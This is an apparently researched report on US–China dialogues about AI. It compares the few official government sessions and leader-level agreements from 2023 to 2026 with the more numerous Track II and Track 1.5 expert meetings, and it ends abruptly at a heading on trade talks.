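# Why unofficial US–China dialogues on AI have met far more often than official ones, and what the gap signals

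## What separates official, semi-official and unofficial talks?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Their government officials rarely meet to discuss it, but scholars, former officials, retired officers and people from industry in both countries have done so regularly since 2019. These participants have no authority to speak for Washington or Beijing.

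In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first session on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led Beijing's team, with support from several other agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. At about the same time, an unofficial group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand, as DefenseScoop reported in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The Americans bound for Thailand included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who by then held no government post. The governments then went more than two years without another session, as Xiao Qian noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), while the unofficial meetings continued.

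### The three tracks

Diplomats sort such meetings into numbered tracks. The fullest definitions for talks between Americans and Chinese come from Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Track I covers any official encounter between serving officials or officers of the two countries. It need not be public: Wheeler includes Henry Kissinger's secret trips to Beijing in the early 1970s. Only in Track I can anyone make a promise on a government's behalf, and that authority has a price. As USIP's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication* explains, officials arrive with a mandate to defend national policy, which leaves them little room to explore what their governments might do differently. (USIP is the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded.)

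Track II brings together people who hold no government office. They usually know their government's position well, but nobody expects them to defend it, and anything they sign commits only themselves. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join scholars and other outsiders, but attend in a private capacity. An official there can test an idea on the other side before it enters the policy process at home. Ideas from Track 1.5 talks therefore reach government more directly than those from Track II. But neither format carries official weight, as USIP points out in a general guide to the tracks, so a Track 1.5 meeting is no closer than a Track II meeting to producing an agreement.

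The line between Track 1.5 and Track II is loose. Wheeler finds "no hard-and-fast rule", and notes that people sometimes still speak of Track II when only a few officials attend. A dialogue on nuclear weapons that began in Beijing in 2004 has been called both. Wheeler recalls that participants at first described it as Track II, and thinks Track 1.5 became the better name as more officials joined. Pacific Forum (2024), the Hawaii institute that helped to run the series, writes that the organisers billed it as Track 1.5.

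The term "track two", meaning unofficial contact between adversaries, is American. Joseph Montville, a US diplomat who specialised in the Middle East, and William Davidson, the president of an institute for psychiatry and foreign affairs, coined it in a 1981 article called "Foreign Policy According to Freud". They wanted a way around the rigid formal diplomacy of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), Montville quoted their original definition, which called such contact open-minded, often altruistic and "strategically optimistic". He also quoted his more sober version from 1987, in which he insisted that track two could not replace relations between governments. It was meant to look for possible solutions out of public view, without bargaining, and to make it safer for leaders to take risks. *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), from CIPS, a centre for international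 policy studies in Ottawa, notes that the practice is older than the name.

Most definitions no longer include altruism. Wheeler treats it as an aspiration at best, because many Americans attend these meetings to advance their own views. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, defined Track II simply as dialogue among non-officials that fills a gap in official dialogue. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York organisation that runs such dialogues, has adopted his definition. It fits US–China dialogue on AI after May 2024 rather well.

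### How an unofficial dialogue works

Most of these meetings exclude the press and follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not say who said it. *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026), for example, summarises an NCAFP dialogue held in May 2026 and reports that "participants" differed over the causes of tension and saw stabilisation as the most realistic near-term aim. The rule lets people speak more freely, but a reader cannot tell whether a conciliatory remark came from a retired general or a junior scholar. The Americans who went to Thailand also asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the meeting was over, to "protect the process".

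Talks are often, but not always, held on neutral ground. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an AI dialogue since 2019 and hold its rounds in third countries, including one in Munich in February 2024. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two private backers, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Neither government pays for the series, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

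The AI dialogues are usually privately funded, but the definition doesn't require it. The US Defense Department spent about $5 million over fifteen years on the nuclear series that began in 2004 and met in Beijing and Hawaii. According to CGSR, a security research centre in California, the department stopped paying in 2019, after Chinese participation had declined and Beijing had still not agreed to official talks. A government cannot end a foundation-funded dialogue by withdrawing a grant.

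The last custom is that participants report back at home. USIP's guide lists confidential briefings and memos for officials, and speeches and articles for everyone else, as "transfer" mechanisms. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. One member, a former senior official who spoke to DefenseScoop anonymously, said that retired officials also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues and hope that the Chinese do the same. The same person assumed that someone at every meeting was gathering intelligence on the Americans, but did not much mind because the purpose was to convey information.

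Sometimes the visitors brief the other government directly. After a security dialogue in the Chinese province of Guizhou in October 2025, American participants met senior Chinese officials, according to the dialogue's American host, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. In 2023 a department head at the Chinese foreign ministry received an American delegation in Beijing during an exchange of visits between scholars, as Zhuang reported in *Chinese scholars visit Washington in attempt to spur academic exchanges*. These meetings did not turn the dialogues themselves into Track I, but they show how close unofficial talks can come to official ones, particularly in Beijing.

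### Why the labels fit China imperfectly

Many Chinese participants in Track II meetings are somewhere between inside and outside government, which the definitions do not allow for. Wheeler concludes that all the Chinese institutions that took part in unofficial nuclear talks had some affiliation with the country's national security organisations. Some belonged to the army. Others presented themselves as think tanks, such as the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which reportedly answers to the Ministry of State Security. Universities have more distance from the state, but the Hoover Institution reported that they, like think tanks, must obtain central government approval before hosting a dialogue in China, including vetting of the topics and the foreign guests.

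CISS, the Chinese host of the longest-running AI dialogue, falls between official and unofficial. It is a university centre, founded in November 2018, and one of its stated aims is to offer "policy suggestions for decision-making", according to Tsinghua CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026). A deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee heads its management committee, according to Tsinghua CISS's staff list. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, had been an ambassador and a vice minister of foreign affairs. In 2018 she became vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, according to Tsinghua CISS's *FU Ying*, so she held a state position when the dialogue with Brookings opened in October 2019. Wheeler's examples of officials are diplomats, military officers, and policy officials and their staff, so it is unclear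 whether a legislator of that rank counts as one.

Her colleagues have similar backgrounds. The centre's director, Da Wei, worked at CICIR for more than two decades, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Da Wei*. Zhou Bo, a fellow at the centre, is a retired senior colonel who served in the defence ministry's foreign affairs office, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *Zhou Bo*. Yao Yunzhu, a member of the centre's academic committee, is a retired major general, according to APLN's *Yunzhu YAO*. In October 2026 Fu Ying led what Tsinghua CISS's *Events Exchanges* calls "the Chinese delegation" to an Arctic conference in Reykjavík, though few American think tanks would describe their own staff as a national delegation.

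The US side also has close ties to government. Shanahan was a general, former officials fill most American delegations, and the Pentagon paid for the nuclear series. The two sides differ less in their participants' careers than in what those people are free to do after leaving office. Wheeler reports that members of American delegations quite often contradict one another in front of their hosts. Groups that oppose official US policy, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, run their own Track II dialogues. No American body keeps track of them all, and many of the American experts at a 2008 workshop on such dialogues were meeting for the first time. Chinese participants, by contrast, have told Americans that they hold coordination sessions before they attend. A meeting that is Track II for the Americans may therefore be closer to Track 1.5 for the Chinese.

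CIPS's *China-Canada Dialogue* (2021) cited comments about who took part in one China–Canada dialogue and what they discussed. It argued that the event was closer to a high-level Chinese lobbying campaign than to Track II, which depends on relatively free-thinking people who can step back from official positions. The biographies at CISS do not support the same verdict on its talks with Brookings. They show that its people are close to the state, but not that the state tells them what to say, and Wheeler concedes that Americans do not know how far Beijing directs what its experts do in these meetings. If a dialogue is meant to carry ideas to governments, a Chinese participant who knows the ministries is also more useful than one who does not.

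Chinese usage of the labels is also uneven. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) describes an August 2026 meeting in Beijing between Chinese government departments, local governments and think tanks and American organisations including the Asia Society, a private body in New York. AI was on the agenda. The report mentions officials only on the Chinese side, so the meeting may have been labelled "1.5" because it brought Chinese officials together with unofficial American participants.

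### What governments can agree to

Only governments can turn an unofficial group's draft into an agreement between them, which can take several forms. The weakest is the parallel readout, in which each government publishes its own account of what the two sides decided and answers only for its own wording. The announcements after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 took this form, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints them together. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026". Both governments also promised a channel for incidents, involving "SI" in the White House text and "AI" in the Chinese one. Super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for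 AI, so the two terms presumably mean the same thing, although many researchers reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability.

A formal agreement, in the broad sense, is a single text that both governments accept, whether or not it is legally binding. The Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* reserves "formal" for legally binding agreements and lists joint statements among the informal ones. A joint statement is the simplest shared text. It usually sets out political commitments with no legal force, and it may announce an intention to negotiate something binding later. A government that breaks such a commitment damages its reputation, but the other side has no legal claim.

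A memorandum of understanding may or may not be legally binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns that the title does not determine which, because the United States has signed memoranda that it regards as binding. The test in US regulations is whether the parties intended to be legally bound, according to the eCFR, the online code of federal rules. Drafters signal that intention through their wording. "Parties" who "shall" do something suggest a binding text, while "participants" who "intend to" do it suggest a political one.

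Under a 2022 law, the State Department must send Congress any non-binding text that could significantly affect foreign policy, and it has already reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The law exempts texts that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so a non-binding understanding between the US and Chinese militaries about AI in weapons could be exempt from reporting.

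Executive agreements and treaties both bind the United States under international law, and international lawyers call both of them treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) describes how American law separates them by procedure. The president can conclude an executive agreement without a Senate vote, on the authority of a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. The extent of those constitutional powers is disputed. A treaty in the American sense needs approval by two-thirds of the Senate and then ratification by the president. Such treaties have made up less than 7 percent of the binding international agreements the United States has entered since the Second World War.

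## Which official US–China talks on AI have been held?

US and Chinese officials are known to have discussed AI in two sessions, one in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and one in New York on 20 September 2026. The governments promised another round for November 2026, but in early December it was still unclear whether it had taken place. The rest of the official record on AI consists of meetings between leaders and the readouts that followed. It includes no treaty, executive agreement or signed memorandum.

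| Date | Place | Who met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | San Francisco | Biden and Xi | Commitment to hold government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Separate readouts, no joint statement |
| 27–28 August 2024 | Beijing | Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi | Agreement on a second round, which never took place |
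| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a dialogue on AI |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | US Treasury and Trade Representative; Chinese vice premier and trade negotiator | AI session within trade talks; US proposal for incident alerts |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | SI Dialogue and incident channel |
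| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Understanding on military AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary |

The table leaves out larger gatherings that both governments attended, such as the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, where both signed the Bletchley Declaration.

### The Biden years

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping committed their governments to talks on AI when they met during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their representatives had been preparing that commitment for months, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The first session took place in Geneva six months later.

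The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team there, and brought senior officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies. China's foreign ministry led its team, with support from agencies including the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The inference is reasonable for China, because the agencies that usually negotiate on the technical side of AI governance did not lead its team. It is weaker for the United States, because the National Security Council coordinates American policy on most sensitive questions.

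The session ended without a joint statement or a joint project, and few people had expected either. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". In their readouts, the Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about US restrictions on their AI industry. Both governments indicated that they wanted to continue. On 6 June Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said again in public that Washington was interested in further talks.

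A second round of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI seemed close after Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. The Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, listed the round among the contacts the two men had agreed to arrange, but gave no date. It did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025. Many people expected Donald Trump's new administration to revive the talks, but it showed little enthusiasm for them until 2026.

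Biden and Xi reached one substantive understanding at their last meeting, held at the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides had recognised that they must "maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons", as quoted by Geopolitechs. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two leaders had confirmed, in formal political language, that AI must not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

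The quoted sentence does not mention AI, and it rules out an automated decision to launch only by requiring a human one. It does not restrict software that detects an incoming missile, ranks targets or recommends a response, although such software could influence the human's decision. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, wants the two governments to go further and agree on detailed procedures for assessing and controlling such risks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026. Sun also refers to the Lima statement as an existing consensus between the two countries. He does not speak for Beijing, but a scholar at a centre so close to the state would be unlikely to build on a consensus that the Chinese government disowned.

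The same article credits the Geneva session with producing the Lima statement. That is possible, since officials who had met once on AI would have found it easier to draft a sentence for their presidents. But the session ended without any substantive agreement, and the article's only evidence for the connection is that the statement came after the session.

### The return to official talks in 2026

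Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced anything by then, and American confirmation came from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

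Bessent counted the planned AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements and thought they could begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. Beijing did not confirm that timetable. The officials met in September, four months after the summit and just over twenty-eight months after Geneva.

The talks took place at the Manhattan headquarters of the bank JPMorgan on Sunday 20 September, because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close much of midtown. The bank lent the space but took no part, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator. Working-level teams continued the talks on Monday.

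Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. He described this as a line of communication, not a treaty. Greer said that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not on the table. The Chinese side did not publicly respond to the proposal. Li said only that the talks had been "not bad" and had included AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" in an article carried by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two sides agreed to meet again on AI but did not settle when, where or in what format.

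On 24 September, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks, the eighth round under the mechanism, also covered tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council.

Attaching AI to the trade negotiations changed who was in charge. Diplomats and security officials had led both teams in Geneva. In New York, all four named participants were economic officials, and the Chinese foreign ministry, which had led in 2024 and had announced the new dialogue in May, was not among the named leads. The arrangement has a practical advantage, since the trade negotiators already meet regularly and have the attention of both presidents. But they would not normally judge whether an AI model is dangerous,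 and the reports from New York do not mention any AI specialists in the room.

### The Washington announcements

Xi made a state visit to the United States from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. Late on Friday the White House released a fact sheet announcing the SI Dialogue and the incident channel, and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reproduces the passages on AI from both texts. They match almost phrase for phrase, so officials had probably negotiated the wording together. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on "risks and benefits", and the governments agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

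The remaining differences are small but have some significance. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, as if it already existed, while the Chinese government wrote that they had agreed to establish it. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments count the New York session as the first. The White House's "by November" left room for an earlier meeting, which the Chinese "in November" did not. Neither passage names a lead agency, so it is unclear whether the trade negotiators will run the dialogue permanently.

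The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the Chinese text kept to "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Xi may have agreed only that Americans could use the new term. Whatever he said, Chinese usage did not match the announced shared position even a day later, which is a reason for caution when only one government has described an agreement.

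Beijing otherwise welcomed the result, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. This work is separate from the incident channel, although the two could overlap if an AI system caused a military accident.

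### What is known about the incident channel

The two presidents agreed to the channel less than a week after the United States proposed it. Some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison describes the channel's purpose fairly well, but the governments have published very little about how it would work.

Berkowitz pointed out on 26 September that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's proposal in New York had set a rough threshold by covering only incidents that amounted to national security events, but the agreed texts refer simply to AI or SI "incidents". If each government may decide for itself what qualifies, it can withhold information about embarrassing incidents without breaking its commitment.

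A working line would also need an office at each end with the authority to answer, and neither the September passages nor the press reports of them identify one. Companies build most of the frontier AI in both countries, so a government can pass on a warning only after learning of the incident from the company involved, a difficulty that did not arise with nuclear hotlines.

Past experience also gives little reason for confidence. In June 2024, more than two years before the agreement, China-US Focus called the idea of a hotline for AI incidents of "questionable value" because earlier arrangements for crisis communication between the two countries had run into problems. The presidents have since endorsed a hotline, but when Bessent discussed it again on 10 November, he still referred to an agreement to establish the channel and did not announce that it was operating.

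### Shenzhen

Bessent made those remarks in New York at the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which hosts its own unofficial dialogues. His speech was the fullest American account so far of the official dialogue's purpose. He said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the SI Dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of them. He also warned that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

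Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it was their third meeting of the year and lasted about an hour. In that hour they discussed AI as well as trade, Iran, Taiwan and other subjects.

American officials have since given several accounts of what the two men agreed about AI. Trump said on the day that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 20 November he went a little further, telling reporters at a White House press conference that he and Xi would work out joint guardrails, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). Both remarks are somewhat at odds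 with his warning in Shenzhen, described in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), that regulation could hamper innovation.

Bessent's account, also from 20 November, was much more specific. In a CNBC interview after his return, he listed an agreement on military AI among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several of his statements, which do not all describe the same commitment. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

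These versions differ greatly in scope. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle has made a military decision, but few officers would call the attack a major operation. Bessent's first version would require a human to be involved in that attack. His last would presumably let the drone go ahead alone once a human had approved the wider operation. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who weighs the evidence and gives the order or one who only watches a screen. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it used a stronger word, requiring human "control".

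The Chinese readout does not confirm any of Bessent's versions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's text, in which Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent described, and arguably broader, but Xi was urging the two countries to do this, not reporting that they had agreed to it. The readout contains nothing about military decisions. It does record that the two sides agreed on a plan of action for what Beijing calls a relationship of "strategic stability", so the drafters were willing to report agreements where they saw them. The phrase "super intelligence" appears once, in a paraphrase of Trump.

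Bessent may be right even though the readout doesn't mention the agreement, since he had just come back from the summit and governments often leave things their leaders discussed out of readouts. Xi may have agreed to a general principle in conversation without regarding it as a commitment. A Chinese text would be especially valuable because by June 2024 Beijing had declined to sign the American-drafted Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty other governments supported. Accepting a rule about humans in military decisions would be a real change in China's dealings with Washington, but so far the evidence for it is one American official's account. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

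On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a "peace declaration" that reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without setting a date. The Korea Times does not list AI among the declaration's contents. Sun had suggested in May that China and the United States should bring other nuclear powers, including Russia, into the Lima consensus on human control, and a declaration by the three largest nuclear powers would have been a natural place to do so.

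### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the round promised for November met as a separate session. Bessent's speech of 10 November could mean that the leaders' meeting would serve as the next exchange, or that the meeting would encourage talks between officials at some other time. Neither Xinhua's readout from Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's CNBC interview mentions a round of the dialogue before or after the summit.

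The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had agreed on in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting six days later and said an agricultural working group would follow soon, Ng reported. If officials had also met on AI in those weeks, one would expect a similar announcement, since both governments had publicly committed to holding the AI round that month. However, they may have met without announcing it, so the silence does not establish that the round did not take place.

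Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reported on 21 November that tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, would probably be left to that meeting. The article does not mention any plans for AI.

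## How many unofficial dialogues have met, and how large is the gap?

Americans and Chinese have held at least ten unofficial rounds of talks devoted to AI since October 2019. Their governments have held two official sessions, the first in Geneva and the second in New York in September 2026. Ten to two is a reasonable summary, but the ratio depends on which meetings are counted. Excluding the New York session because it was part of the trade talks makes it ten to one. Counting every known meeting with AI on the agenda, official and unofficial, makes it little more than two to one. The count of ten is a minimum because organizers often prefer not to announce unofficial talks.

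### The two series devoted to AI

The Brookings–CISS dialogue accounts for nine of the ten rounds. It began in October 2019 and had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to an interim report Tsinghua CISS published that April. The ninth took place in Munich on 18 February. The rounds were six and a half months apart on average, a steady pace for a period that included a pandemic and a change of American president.

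The interim report lists seventeen members of the Chinese team, about a third of whom work at CISS. The others include two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, a specialist in military law, a professor of human–computer interaction, and Liu Chong, who directs international security research at CICIR. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

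The last total that either host appears to have published is nine rounds, and it is now more than two and a half years old. In the spring of 2024 Brookings expected the series to "continue apace", and there are signs that it did. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, still included talks organised by Tsinghua and Brookings among the "recurring" dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* says that Track II dialogues between the two countries "have continued quietly over the past few years", but does not name any. At its earlier pace, the Brookings–CISS series would have reached its thirteenth round by August 2026 and its fourteenth by early December. This projection assumes that the worsening of relations in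 2025 did not slow the meetings down, so nine is the safer figure.

The tenth round is the meeting in Thailand in May 2024. It belonged to a series that seems to predate its work on AI, since DefenseScoop reported that one expert proposed AI as a topic around 2018. When Shanahan joined, around 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They later moved on to testing military AI, and in Thailand the Americans hoped to finalise standards for it. This work clearly took several meetings, but DefenseScoop does not number the rounds or name a host or funder, so only the Thailand meeting can safely be counted.

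The Thailand talks and the Brookings–CISS dialogue were probably separate series, but this is not certain. DefenseScoop's sources described AI as an addition to existing talks, whereas Brookings and CISS set up their dialogue to discuss it. CISS also published its interim report only a month before the Thailand meeting, and its summary of the project's work includes no testing standards. However, ITU's report mentions the two in a single phrase that could describe one series or two. Both groups also discussed military AI, spent a long time on definitions, and met in third countries. If the two series were the same, the Thailand meeting would be the tenth round of the Brookings–CISS dialogue, and the total would still be ten.

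### Wider groups and broader agendas

Three other series are relevant but are not US–China talks on AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are devoted to AI but are not bilateral. Four computer scientists convene them: Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada, Stuart Russell, who works in California, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The group first met in October 2023 and met again in March 2024. Several people from Chinese industry and leading policy experts also attended the March meeting. The group later issued statements from Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, so it has met at least four times.

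The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit, runs a bilateral dialogue on the digital economy that covers much more than AI, with semiconductors also on the agenda. It set up this Track II dialogue in 2019, the same year that Brookings and CISS began theirs. According to the Committee, the first Chinese partner was the Guanchao Cyber Forum, part of a Chinese conference on internet security, and the China-U.S. Green Fund took over in 2022. The eighth round brought together former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. They issued a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

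Of the three dialogues, the Track 1.5 dialogue that includes the Asia Society met most recently. It began in 2023 and held its third round in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Global Times, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that the agenda included AI, political trust, trade, and science and technology. The dialogue's participants come from political parties, business, civil society, universities and think tanks, so AI specialists may have been a small minority.

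| Series | Hosts or conveners | Began | Known rounds | Latest known round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and international security | Brookings; Tsinghua CISS | October 2019 | 9 | Munich, 18 February 2024 |
| The series that met in Thailand | Not named by DefenseScoop | AI proposed around 2018 | 1 with a known date | Thailand, May 2024 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang | October 2023 | 4 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
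| Digital economy | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations; China-U.S. Green Fund | 2019 | 8 | Beijing, 28–31 October 2025 |
| Track 1.5 dialogue | Chinese government departments and think tanks; Asia Society among the American participants | 2023 | 3 | Beijing, 25 August 2026 |

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, holds its own expert dialogues, but they are not in the table because no dated rounds are available.

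### Concordia AI's count

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has tried to build a systematic database of Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. It summarised the results in *The State of AI Safety in China*, published on 14 May 2024, the day of the Geneva session. Concordia counted 8 dialogues focused on AI since 2022, of which 2 were mainly about the safety and governance of frontier AI. It put the number of dialogues between China and the United States alone, on all subjects, at more than 40.

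Concordia does not define "dialogue", but its figure of 8 almost certainly refers to series rather than individual meetings. It describes IDAIS as "one frontier AI safety Track 2 dialogue" and says that it had met twice. If Concordia had counted meetings, IDAIS would have accounted for all the frontier dialogues on its list, and Concordia would have had no reason to call it one of them. The 8 series may have held many more than 8 meetings. Brookings and CISS alone had held nine, though some took place before 2022.

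Concordia's 8 can't be compared directly with the single session in Geneva, because Concordia counted series of dialogues rather than individual meetings. It also included dialogues between China and Western countries other than the United States, so a fair comparison would need those countries' official contacts with China as well. France and China, for example, issued a joint statement on AI and global governance on 6 May 2024, eight days before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. Because Concordia's count includes these other countries, dividing 8 by 40 does not give AI's share of US–China dialogues. But if there were more than 40 US–China series and at most 8 of them focused on AI, the great majority of unofficial dialogues between the two countries were about something else.

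Most participants in the dialogues in the database were experts in foreign policy or military affairs. Fewer were scientists, people from industry, or specialists in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Chinese team in the Brookings–CISS dialogue fits this pattern fairly well, but IDAIS, which scientists convene, is an exception.

Concordia's count of 8 dates from spring 2024, and the number is probably higher now. Concordia had already observed an increase during 2023. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a University of Oxford report, mentions an increase in Track II dialogues over a period when the governments held one round of official talks. A Chinese-language commentary from Tsinghua CISS, written after the governments had agreed to resume them, also mentions a growing number of Track II dialogues. Neither gives a number. Concordia released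 a new edition of its report on 14 July 2026, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China.

### How the ratio depends on the rule

The table below compares the number of unofficial and official meetings under five counting rules and at three dates. February 2024 is when CISS last gave a total for its series. August 2026 is the last month before official talks resumed, and early December 2026 is the latest date for which information is available. Each cell gives the unofficial or semi-official number first.

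| What counts | February 2024 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, US–China only, AI as the sole subject, no trade talks | 9 to 0 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| The same, but with the AI session inside the trade talks | 9 to 0 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 2 |
| The same, with IDAIS added | 10 to 0 | 14 to 1 | 14 to 2 |
| Rounds, US–China only, AI as one item or more | about 16 to 1 | 21 to 6 | 21 to 9 |
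| Series, US–China only, AI as the sole subject | 2 to 0 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 2 |

As of February 2024, the governments had not yet held a session on AI, so most of the comparisons at that date have no ratio. Brookings and CISS held their ninth round before the officials held their first. This is perhaps the clearest evidence of the gap, because it does not depend on estimates of what happened later.

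#### Trade talks

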